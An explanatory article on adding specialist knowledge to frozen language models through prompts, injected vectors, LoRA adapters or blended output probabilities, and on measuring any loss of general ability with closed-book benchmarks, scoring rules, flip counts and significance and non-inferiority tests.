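# The effect of added specialist knowledge on a frozen language model's general abilities, and how to measure it

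## What does it mean to add specialist knowledge to a frozen model?

Adding specialist knowledge to a frozen language model means giving a general-purpose model information about a field such as immunology, materials science or law without changing its weights, the numbers set by its original training. Companies and laboratories do this because a general model's training data rarely cover what a specialist needs, such as a firm's unpublished test reports or the conventions of a small research field.

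A language model is a program that continues text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model that Apple (2024) built to run on its phones has a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens. For each token in the text, the program looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The layers mostly multiply the vectors by large tables of numbers, which are the model's weights, or parameters. Apple's phone model has about 3 billion of them.

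Training sets the model's weights. An algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this many times. The model's knowledge of French grammar and its knowledge of the capital of Peru end up spread over the same weights.

A frozen base model is a trained general model whose original weights stay fixed when someone adds specialist knowledge. Adding this knowledge is usually called injection, and the term covers any means by which the new knowledge affects the model's answers.

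### Why an operator would freeze a model

One reason to keep the base model frozen is to save storage. Full fine-tuning trains a model further on specialist examples and changes all of its weights, so an operator with a hundred customers in a hundred fields has to store a hundred complete models. If the base stays frozen, the operator stores one base and a hundred small add-ons. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) writes this total as $N S_a + S_b$, for $N$ fields, an add-on of size $S_a$ and a base of size $S_b$. By Apple's figures, its phone model, compressed to an average of 3.7 bits per weight, takes up roughly 1.4 gigabytes, and an add-on for one feature typically takes tens of megabytes. At 50 megabytes each, a hundred add-ons would need 5 gigabytes on top of the base, compared with about 140 gigabytes for a hundred full copies.

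Enterprise clouds run thousands of such variants on one shared base, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), but there is little public evidence of the real numbers. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined 62 systems built for this kind of sharing. Among the papers that stated a number, the median main experiment used only 20 variants. Kliukovkin also found no public log of language-model requests that records which variant each request used.

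Another reason is validation. An operator who has tested one version of a model thoroughly does not want to repeat the work for every customer. Drug manufacturing offers a written version of this concern in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule of 2025 on artificial intelligence in medicines factories. The draft covers only static models, whose parameters no longer adapt to new data. It requires the manufacturer to document any change to a tested model, to evaluate whether the model needs retesting, and to justify a decision not to retest. It is an analogy and no more, because the draft keeps large language models out of critical uses altogether. (In mid-2026 the European Medicines Agency was reassessing that exclusion, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* notice reported.)

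The operator can also remove the specialist part if it turns out to be wrong, out of date or legally problematic, and so recover the original model. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a correcting pathway that runs beside frozen weights. Switching it off restores the original predictions unchanged.

Each add-on does depend on its base model. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer noted that each custom add-on works with one version of Apple's model and needs retraining whenever that model changes. The reply was that Apple would stop supporting such add-ons from version 27 of its operating systems.

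### Four routes for the knowledge

Depending on the method, the new knowledge enters the computation in the text, in the vectors made from the text, inside the layers, or in the final probabilities.

The most familiar way to add specialist knowledge to a frozen model is to put text in its prompt. For example, when a pharmacist asks a hospital's assistant about a drug interaction, a search program inserts the relevant page of the hospital's guidelines before the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists its advantages and weak points. Updating is easy because new documents need no new training, but the answer depends on the quality of the search, and the model can accept only a limited amount of text at once.

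An operator can also supply the knowledge as vectors instead of text. The model converts every token into a vector before the first layer, so the operator can insert vectors that correspond to no word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed a few such vectors before the input and trained only those, with the whole model frozen. For a model of 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors had 20,480 trainable numbers per task. These vectors are the same for every question in a task, whereas GAG, a newer system described by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, computes new ones for each question. A question about a vaccine ingredient, for example, first goes to a small immunology model. Another small network converts that model's internal state into four vectors, which replace four placeholder tokens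 in the large model's prompt.

Extra weights go inside the layers. In LoRA, the most common form, the operator takes a frozen table $W$ that turns an input vector $x$ into $Wx$, and adds two thin trained tables $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

A law firm might train $A$ and $B$ on contract questions and load them beside the general model. The add-on can also be a memory table. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) use runs of two or three tokens as keys to stored vectors. When a phrase typical of medical exam questions appears, the system looks up the matching vectors and adds them to the model's internal state at that point in the text.

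The last route leaves the model's interior alone and works on its output. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, run a specialist model next to the frozen one and blend their probabilities for the next token:

$$p_{\text{fused}} = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{mem}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen model's probability, $p_{\text{mem}}$ is the specialist model's, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the specialist model. If the frozen model gives the correct statute number a probability of 10% and a legal model gives it 70%, an even blend ($\lambda = 0.5$) gives it 40%.

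Song and colleagues also use four categories, but not the same ones. Theirs include fine-tuning the model's own weights, which can't be done if the model is frozen, and wording prompts carefully, which draws out knowledge the model already has but adds none.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network learns a second task, it tends to lose the first, often abruptly. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and avoiding it is much of the appeal of freezing a model. In a 1989 experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the addition facts for one (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the facts for two. After a single round of the new facts, it could no longer answer the old ones correctly.

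Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain why a network trained on a new task B forgets an old task A. The two tasks share weights, and training on B changes weights that mattered for A. The training loss measures only errors on B, so it doesn't penalize changes that ruin A. Their remedy adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value, which they compare to a spring on each weight. The penalty is larger, and the spring stiffer, for weights that mattered more to A.

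*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that today's much larger models still lose general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, when they are fine-tuned on a narrow task. Wang and colleagues think modern assistants may be especially prone to this loss, because an assistant learns to follow instructions in a late stage of training and, according to earlier work they cite, further fine-tuning pulls the model back towards its behaviour before that stage.

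Freezing is the extreme case of the spring idea, in which none of the old weights move and the new task gets its own weights. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adapters, small trainable modules placed between the layers of a frozen language model, and concluded that such a model has "perfect memory of previous tasks". Apple similarly claimed that its phone model keeps its general knowledge because the original parameters do not change.

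The claim is right for the setting Houlsby and colleagues had in mind, a cloud service that receives one classification task after another, gives each its own adapter, and always knows which task an input belongs to. Inputs for the first task go through the first adapter, which does not change when later adapters are trained. But users of a general assistant with a specialist add-on ask about contracts and football in the same conversation, and unless something prevents it, the football question goes through the contract weights too.

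### Removable does not mean unchanged

Because the weights are frozen, the operator can remove the addition and recover the original model exactly, but the model may behave differently while the addition is attached.

In the LoRA formula, $Wx + BAx$, removing the second term leaves exactly $Wx$, the original layer's output. This works only if the operator has kept $W$. Kliukovkin explains that some systems merge $BA$ into $W$ for speed, and the merged copy then serves only that variant. With the second term in place, the layer's output shifts by $BAx$. In the smallest case, $A$ is a single row of numbers and $B$ is a single column. Then $Ax$ is one number, which measures how far the input points along that row, and $BAx$ is the column $B$ scaled by that number. The adapter leaves the layer's output unchanged only for inputs with no component along $A$.

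Training could make general questions such inputs, but the standard procedure does not aim for this. It chooses the new weights to minimize error on specialist examples and does not count error on general questions. The same omission causes forgetting in fine-tuning, where training changes the old weights. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe LoRA as reducing forgetting without removing it, and the size of the losses has to be measured.

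Adding knowledge through the prompt or by blending in a specialist model can also affect answers to general questions, even though the base model's weights don't change. A page about catalysts, pasted before a question about Tudor kings, enters into the computation of every token of the answer. In a blend that gives the specialist model a weight of $\lambda = 0.3$, the right answer to a general question loses 30% of its probability if the specialist model assigns it zero probability. The draft *Annex 22* sensibly applies its rule on changes to the system around a model as well as to the model itself, since validating the bare model does not validate the model with its add-on.

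### When to use the knowledge

The timing of an injection matters as well as its form, a point central to Hou and Wang's work. Always-on injection, which is how LoRA normally works, applies the added knowledge to every input, even those outside the specialist field. In selective activation, a component called a router applies the knowledge only when the input, or part of it, appears to need it.

Routers work at different scales. GAG's router makes one choice per question. It compares the question with clusters of earlier questions and sends it to either the bare model or one of the specialist modules. Wang and colleagues let $\lambda$ vary from token to token, so the legal model can supply a statute number and contribute nothing to the rest of the sentence. Hou and Wang's memory responds to short phrases, and an additional learned control scales its contribution.

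A perfect router would remove the problem for purely general questions, because the bare model would answer them all. Real routers make mistakes, though. Fields share vocabulary, so a crude router may classify a history question about the catalyst of a revolution as chemistry. Using the specialist knowledge on an input that does not need it is called a false activation. Some questions also need specialist and general abilities at once, and a single yes-or-no choice per question cannot separate the two.

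### The goal as a formula

Li and colleagues state what a good injection should achieve as an optimisation problem with a constraint:

$$\min_{\mathcal{A}_1,\dots,\mathcal{A}_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}_i(x),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_0}\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}_0(x),y)\big]\le R_0+\epsilon.$$

There are $N$ specialist fields, and $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the injection mechanism for field $i$, which the designer chooses. The base model's weights do not appear under the "min" because they are frozen. $\mathcal{D}_i$ represents the questions $x$ that people ask in field $i$, each paired with its correct answer $y$. The system's answer is $\hat{y}_i(x)$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong that answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over the questions. The first line therefore minimizes the average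 error on specialist questions, summed over the fields.

The second line is the constraint. $\mathcal{D}_0$ stands for general questions, meaning those outside every specialist field. $R_0$ is the frozen model's average error on them with nothing attached. The regression margin, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest loss of general performance the operator will accept, fixed in advance. Suppose the bare model gets 40 general questions in 100 wrong and the operator sets the margin at one more wrong answer in 100. An add-on that halves the error on immunology questions but raises the general error to 43 in 100 fails the constraint, because the limit is 41.

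The constraint can rule out an add-on only if $\hat{y}_0$ is the answer that the whole system returns to a general question, including when the router sends the question the wrong way. In GAG, a general question is supposed to take a route on which nothing is injected. If $\hat{y}_0$ meant the answer on that route, the left side would equal $R_0$ by construction, and every add-on would satisfy the constraint.

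Experiments must determine which kinds of specialist knowledge injection, if any, push the general error above $R_0 + \epsilon$. Measuring that error exactly would require every general question that users might ask. Nobody can collect them all, so researchers use a sample, usually closed-book benchmarks. These are sets of questions that the model must answer from its own weights with no documents supplied.

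## How do closed-book benchmarks work as a regression check?

To use a closed-book benchmark as a regression check, a researcher asks the bare model and the model with its add-on the same questions and compares their scores. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) had used the test earlier, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, to measure how many facts a language model stores in its weights. Most question-answering systems of the time either received a passage containing the answer or searched documents for one, like a student in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues gave their models only the question and called the task closed-book question answering.

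Their models were versions of Google's T5, which they trained further on questions paired with short answers. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the smallest version, with 220 million weights, got 23.8% right, and a version with 11 billion got 42.3%. Later researchers often skipped the extra training and just prompted the model, as a check on a frozen model requires.

### What a right answer shows

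A right answer usually means that the model recalled the fact. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) supports this by comparing models trained on ordinary text with models of the same design trained on anonymised text. A 1.7-billion-weight model answered 34.7% of one set of factual questions correctly after training on ordinary text, and 3.9% after training on anonymised text. On a second set the figures were 33.4% and 1.8%.

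Models get a few answers right by guessing. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that models can use clues in a person's name to guess their nationality, and that they often answer "red" when asked for a colour.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that models have difficulty both remembering details and answering questions about the details they have remembered. A frozen model's weights stay the same when knowledge is added, so the addition cannot have erased a fact. If the model used to answer a question correctly and now fails, either the addition interferes with recall, or the model still recalls the fact but words it in a way that the scoring rejects.

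### The six sets in the GAG check

Li and colleagues checked GAG, their system for injecting specialist vectors, on six public question sets. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into a search engine, such as "who plays red on orange is new black" (Kate Mulgrew). WebQuestions also comes from web queries, with answers in Freebase, a public database of facts. TriviaQA comes from quiz-league websites, and FreebaseQA pairs trivia-style questions with Freebase entries. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. A question of this kind would be "In which country was the director of *Titanic* born?", which requires the director's name and then the birthplace.

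Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that the existing question sets mostly covered well-known subjects. They sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and used hand-written templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions. The fact that Kate Mulgrew is an actor would become something like "What is Kate Mulgrew's occupation?" Many of the subjects are far more obscure than Mulgrew. On the 4,000 least popular ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003, one of the largest models of its day, got only 19% right.

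The table gives the scores of the bare Qwen3-8B, the frozen base model in GAG. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Set | Kind of question | Right answers out of 1,135 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | Trivia, with answers in Freebase | 693 | 61.06 |
| HotpotQA | Several facts in combination | 326 | 28.72 |
| Natural Questions | Search-engine queries | 399 | 35.15 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz-league questions | 617 | 54.36 |
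| WebQuestions | Web queries, with answers in Freebase | 567 | 49.96 |
| PopQA | Template questions, many on obscure subjects | 269 | 23.70 |
| Average | | | 42.16 |

Without the add-on, the model answers 2,871 of the 6,810 questions correctly. Only those questions can reveal a loss, because the model already gets the rest wrong. PopQA is the weakest check of the six benchmarks, with 269 correct answers.

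### The protocol, step by step

Li and colleagues drew 1,135 questions at random from the official development or test portion of each set, because they considered the full portions larger than necessary. Based on the sizes in *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022), this is about a third of Natural Questions (3,610 test questions), a tenth of TriviaQA (11,313) and more than half of WebQuestions (2,032). Every system got the same questions, so that none could benefit from an easier selection.

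Each general question goes into a minimal prompt, "Please answer the following question", with the model's step-by-step reasoning mode off. The model samples each token at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The bare model's score could therefore vary slightly between runs, in addition to the sampling error from using 1,135 questions rather than all possible ones. Wang and colleagues also use sampled answers in some of their general tests, and they average those results over five runs.

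Answers are scored by exact match after normalisation. In the usual procedure, which Roberts and colleagues describe, a program puts the model's answer and the reference answers into lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so "Kate Mulgrew." becomes "kate mulgrew". The question scores one if the model's answer then equals any of the references, and zero otherwise.

The last step averages the six percentages. In the constraint from the previous section, the bare model's average error $R_0$ is $100 - 42.16 = 57.84\%$. Li and colleagues don't give a value for the regression margin $\epsilon$. With a margin of one percentage point, an operator would accept up to 68 more wrong answers across the 6,810 questions.

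### Leaving out the retrieval systems

Li and colleagues compared GAG with two retrieval systems on specialist questions but left both systems out of the check of general abilities. They argue that searching open-domain documents would change the test, and with search turned off, a retrieval system is the same as the base model, whose score they already had.

Letting a system look up the answers to general questions could raise its accuracy enough to hide any interference with its own recall. In *NanoKnow* (2026), all the models became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

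Testing with search turned off is fair only for a system that would turn it off in use. Many retrieval systems search on every question. If someone asked the hospital assistant from the previous section about Tudor kings, it would still add the closest-matching page of its guidelines to the prompt. Its operator needs to know how well the model performs with that page in the prompt, and the score of the model alone doesn't measure that.

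A better check for such a system would leave the search on, pointed at the specialist documents, and ask the general questions. A collection of immunology papers is unlikely to name the cast of *Orange Is the New Black*, so the test would remain closed-book in effect, and a fall in the score would measure the harm done by irrelevant text. Li and colleagues did something close to this with another system, in which a specialist model writes background text that goes into the prompt of every question. There is reason to expect some harm. Mallen and colleagues found that large models sometimes did worse on popular subjects when given Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, because the passages could mislead them.

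### Points, percentages and retention

If the base model scores $B$ and the model with its addition scores $A$, there are three common ways to state the change:

$$\text{loss in points} = B - A,\qquad \text{relative change} = \frac{A-B}{B},\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{A}{B}.$$

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on five general benchmarks before and after full fine-tuning on biology tasks. The average score fell from 80.56 to 67.04. This drop can be reported as a loss of 13.52 points, a relative change of −16.8%, or a retention of 83.2%. A reader who sees "16.8%" without the base score can easily mistake it for a loss of 16.8 points.

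The same drop in points is a larger relative loss when the base score is low. Losing five points would be a relative loss of 8% on FreebaseQA and 21% on PopQA. One more wrong answer lowers retention by 1/693 on FreebaseQA and by 1/269 on PopQA, so averaging the six retention figures would give a PopQA question more than two and a half times the weight of a FreebaseQA question. Averaging the raw scores, as Li and colleagues do, weights every question equally.

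An average can hide a large drop on one test. Hou and Wang trained a LoRA add-on for Qwen3-8B to sort news articles by topic, and reported an average retention of 89.1% over three unrelated tests. The model improved slightly on medical and school science questions, with retention of 104.3% and 100.8%, but its accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, fell from 71.91% to 44.67%, a retention of 62.1%. An operator who allowed the average to fall by up to, say, 15% would have approved this add-on.

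Even within a single test, changes in individual answers can cancel out in the score. Hou and Wang also compared answers question by question. When they attached their own memory add-on, trained on news, to Qwen3-4B, the model's accuracy on 4,183 medical questions went from 53.65% to 53.60%. Yet 3.80% of the questions (about 159) went from right to wrong, and 3.75% (about 157) went from wrong to right. Counting these reversals, or flips, requires no extra testing, since the researcher already has both sets of answers.

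### Exact match confuses style with knowledge

*Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering tests, notes that exact match gives a score of zero for even a small deviation from the reference. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give an example where the reference answer is "1995" and the model replies "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." The reply is correct, but it scores zero because normalisation turns it into "michael jordan returned to nba in 1995", which does not match "1995".

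Suppose a bare model can answer 60 out of 100 questions but gives only 50 of those answers in the short form that the scoring accepts, so it scores 50. An add-on trained on long scientific explanations makes its answers longer. The model can still answer all 60 questions, but it now gives only 30 of the answers in the short form. The check shows a 20-point loss, although the model has lost no knowledge.

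Kamalloo and colleagues report something close to a real case of this. They asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and judged the answers by hand. Given only the question, the model scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 sample questions and answers placed before the question, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The weights were identical both times. Exact match alone would suggest that removing the samples lowered the model's accuracy by 21.3 points, but the human judges found a drop of 4.4 points.

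Exact match can reject correct answers even when they are short. Roberts and colleagues read 150 T5 answers that exact match had rejected and found that only 62% were wrong. For a question about *Orange Is the New Black*, exact match had rejected "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", Kate Mulgrew's full name. For other questions, the list of reference answers was incomplete, or the right answer depended on when someone asked. After correcting for these problems, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, compared with about 35% for their best models under exact match.

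A scoring rule that is equally strict before and after the addition shrinks a real loss but does not create a false one. The comparison can mislead more seriously if the addition changes how the model writes, which specialist training can easily do. In Li and colleagues' two specialist fields, the reference answers are often free-form prose, and the general prompt does not ask for brevity. GAG is largely protected because its router is supposed to send general questions to the bare model. The always-on systems in the same comparison lack this protection, so part of any loss they show may come from a change in style. Conversely, an add-on trained on one-word answers could raise the exact-match score even as the model becomes less able to use some of its knowledge.

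### Other ways to score

A simple alternative is answer containment, which Mallen and colleagues used for PopQA. It counts an answer as right if a reference appears anywhere in it, so the sentence about Michael Jordan passes. Differences in wording still cause failures. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a reply containing "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010". Containment also favours long answers. A model that lists five candidate actors is more likely to include the right one, and a reply that mentions Kate Mulgrew only to rule her out would count as correct. An add-on that makes answers longer could hide a loss this way.

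Li and colleagues' scores may partly reflect containment matching, which accepts a reply if it contains the reference answer. InstructGPT scored only 14.6% by exact match on the whole of Natural Questions when it received no sample answers. Qwen3-8B's 35.15%, from a prompt that does not request short answers, is surprisingly high if the matching was strict. The comparison between systems would still hold under containment matching, but these base scores are not safely comparable with exact-match results from another paper.

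A researcher can also skip the written answer and measure the probability that the model gives to the reference. For a question $x$ and a reference answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the log-probability is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Measuring the probability of the correct answer detects changes too small to alter the model's output. If an add-on lowers the probability of "1995" from 60% to 45% and "1995" remains the most probable answer, a model that always picks the most probable token still writes it, and its exact-match score does not change. But probability also depends on style. A model that tends to begin with "Michael Jordan returned" gives "1995" a low probability as its first token, even if it has learned the date. A fall in probability also does not show how many users would receive a wrong answer.

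The remaining option is a judge model, a second language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. Judges cope well with paraphrase. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, InstructGPT as judge accepted 70% of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. But it also accepted 30 of 47 long answers that contained made-up material and that human judges had marked wrong, so it scored the model that wrote them at 77.1%, compared with 71.4% from the humans. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of the 47. Current models are far stronger than either, so these error rates are probably out of date. The direction of the error still matters for a regression check, because if an add-on makes a model write longer and more confident answers, a judge that wrongly accepts such answers will understate the loss in ability. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* also found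 that its judge, GPT-3.5, was sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to extra material in the answer.

Kamalloo's two human judges also disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly over questions that were ambiguous, had several possible answers or had answers that change over time. It would be slow for people to read all 6,810 answers from each system. They could read only the flips, the questions whose mark changed after the addition, and decide whether the model had lost the fact or only worded it differently.

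## How small a loss can the check detect?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions people might ask, so luck affects every score. A model that could answer 42% of all general questions will score a little above or below 42% on a few thousand of them. A one-point drop after an add-on may be due to damage or only to chance, and how well a researcher can tell which depends largely on the number of questions.

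### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would answer a fraction $p$ of all quiz questions correctly, and a researcher asks it $n$ of them, drawn at random. Each question scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of one score is its average squared distance from $p$:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over $n$ questions has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error:

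$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report the standard error beside every benchmark score, instead of only putting the highest score in bold, as was usual.

In the check that Li and colleagues ran, the bare model got 54.36% on the 1,135 TriviaQA questions, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.248/1135}$, or 1.5 points. The standard errors for the other five sets are between 1.3 and 1.5 points. Adding the six variances, dividing by 36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.57 points for the six-set average. If the errors of two systems are independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $0.57\times\sqrt2=0.81$ points. Two systems of equal ability would then differ by up to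 1.6 points in 95% of such comparisons.

This covers luck in the questions and in the model's answers, but not the effects of the scoring rule.

### Comparing answers question by question

The figure of 0.81 assumes that each system was tested on a separate random sample of questions. Li and colleagues gave every system the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both systems' scores and barely changes the gap between them.

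To use this, the researcher counts the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called the first a negative flip and the second a positive flip. They studied image classifiers, and their example was photo software whose new version mislabels old photos that the previous version labelled correctly. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the same measure to language models.

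Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference in scores, with 0 meaning that the systems agree. The square of that contribution is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so if gains and losses nearly balance, the variance per question is about $f$, the share of questions that flipped. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{f/n}$.

In a constructed example, a bare model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. With an add-on, it loses 40 of those answers and gains 38 others, so it gets 498 right. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points for the difference. Pairing the results by question gives 0.88 points, because only 7.8% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

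McNemar's test, from 1947, asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than luck would allow. It sets aside the 922 unchanged questions. If the add-on does no harm, each of the 78 flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(40-38)^2}{40+38}=0.05,$$

far below the 3.84 that the usual 5% level requires. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version that looks only for losses and computes the coin-toss probability exactly. Here, the chance of 40 or more losses in 78 fair tosses is about 45%. It would take 47 losses against 31 gains to bring that chance below 5%.

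The table applies both methods to the check by Li and colleagues. The last row assumes that 8% of answers flip.

| Quantity | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one set | 1.3 to 1.5 | ±2.5 to ±2.9 |
| One system, six-set average | 0.57 | ±1.1 |
| Gap between two systems, one set | 1.8 to 2.1 | ±3.5 to ±4.1 |
| Gap, six-set average, scores treated as independent | 0.81 | ±1.6 |
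| Gap, six-set average, question by question | 0.34 | ±0.7 |

Anyone who has only the published percentages can't count flips and has to use the fourth row. That row overstates the uncertainty, because both scores come from the same questions. A gap well over 1.6 points in that check is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but a smaller one could be either luck or a real difference.

### Equal scores, different answers

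Gains and losses nearly cancelled in the constructed example, as they did in Hou and Wang's medical test, and this is common. Yan and colleagues cite two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they classified 10.4% of the images differently. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and versions compressed to store their weights in fewer bits. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

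Gains keep pace with losses even though a right answer can go wrong in many ways and a wrong one can be corrected in only one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) offers an explanation for multiple-choice tests. A model usually gives its correct answers a much higher probability than the runner-up, so a small disturbance rarely changes them. Its wrong answers have smaller leads and change more often, and with four options, at least a third of those changes are to the right answer. This effect should be weaker on closed-book questions, which offer no short list of options.

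A high flip rate does not by itself show that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion weights twice on 25,282 questions, using the same command. Rounding errors in the hardware's arithmetic flipped 1.3% of the scores. The researchers then tested two versions that do some of the computation at 8-bit precision. One flipped 8.7% of the scores, but its accuracy stayed within 0.04 percentage points of the original. The other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points, with roughly 1,240 answers lost and 1,040 gained. If both kinds of flip were equally likely, a gap that large would occur about twice in 100,000 tries. The balance between the two kinds of flip shows whether average ability fell. The number of negative flips also matters to users, who may have relied on an answer that is now wrong.

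### Finding no drop and ruling one out

McNemar's test found no significant drop in the example with 40 losses and 38 gains, but that doesn't show the add-on is safe. The measured loss is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.88, so the true loss could plausibly be as high as $0.2+1.645\times0.88=1.65$ points. The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided bound that the true loss exceeds only 5% of the time. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a drop, so an operator who treats "no significant drop" as a pass rewards small tests.

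A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the regression margin, $\epsilon$, and the add-on passes only if the data contradict that assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the formal version. In practice, the operator fixes $\epsilon$ before the test, computes the upper bound on the loss as above, and approves the add-on if the bound is below $\epsilon$. The bound in the example is 1.65 points, so the add-on passes with a margin of two points and fails with a margin of one.

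The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well inside the study's 10-point margin. With enough questions, even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model.

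Few developers declare a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin. In 69% of the older comparisons in Singh's collection, the test had too few questions either to detect a difference or to show that any difference was under two points.

The margin should be based on how much loss the operator can tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets its margin at two points and explains that this is about the smallest difference it can detect with 2,000 test items. That is sensible for interpreting an existing test, but it is a poor basis for deciding what customers will accept. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying the margin to an outside requirement, such as a service agreement, before anyone sees the data.

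### How many questions a one-point margin needs

The required number of questions is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The 1.645 gives an add-on whose true loss equals the margin at most a 5% chance of approval. The 0.842 gives a harmless add-on an 80% chance of approval, which is called the power of the test. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference on one question.

For two independent sets of scores, $\sigma^2$ is $2p(1-p)$, which averages 0.45 over the six sets. With $\epsilon=0.01$, this requires about 28,000 questions per system. In a paired comparison, $\sigma^2$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 8%, close to the 7.55% that Hou and Wang found in their medical test, about 5,000 questions are enough. The 6,810 questions that Li and colleagues used would be enough for a one-point margin if they compared answers one by one and no more than 11% flipped. Without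 pairing, the same questions are enough for a two-point margin.

Both figures apply only if the add-on does no harm. If it lowers the score by half a point, the test has to distinguish a loss of 0.5 from a loss of 1, which is half the original distance. Halving the distance quadruples the number of questions needed, so the paired test needs about 20,000. An operator with a one-point margin and 5,000 questions will reject many add-ons whose true loss is within the margin.

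Singh uses the same formula to plan tests for compressed models and finds that a harder benchmark does not need more questions. At a two-point margin, GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs 749 questions, while the easier MMLU needs 2,164, because compression typically flips 4.8% of answers on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU. But Singh's test is two-sided, so it also requires showing that the model has not improved by more than the margin. With the number of questions the formula gives, that test has a power of about 60%, not the stated 80%. A regression check needs only the one-sided version, because an improvement is acceptable.

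### Noise from sampled answers

Li and colleagues sample answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the bare model would get some questions right in one run and wrong in another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, measured this variation at the same temperature on 40 hard maths and programming problems. An unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion weights was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 31 of them, a flip rate of 22.5%. At that rate, a one-point margin would need about 14,000 paired questions. Short factual answers probably vary less than long calculations.

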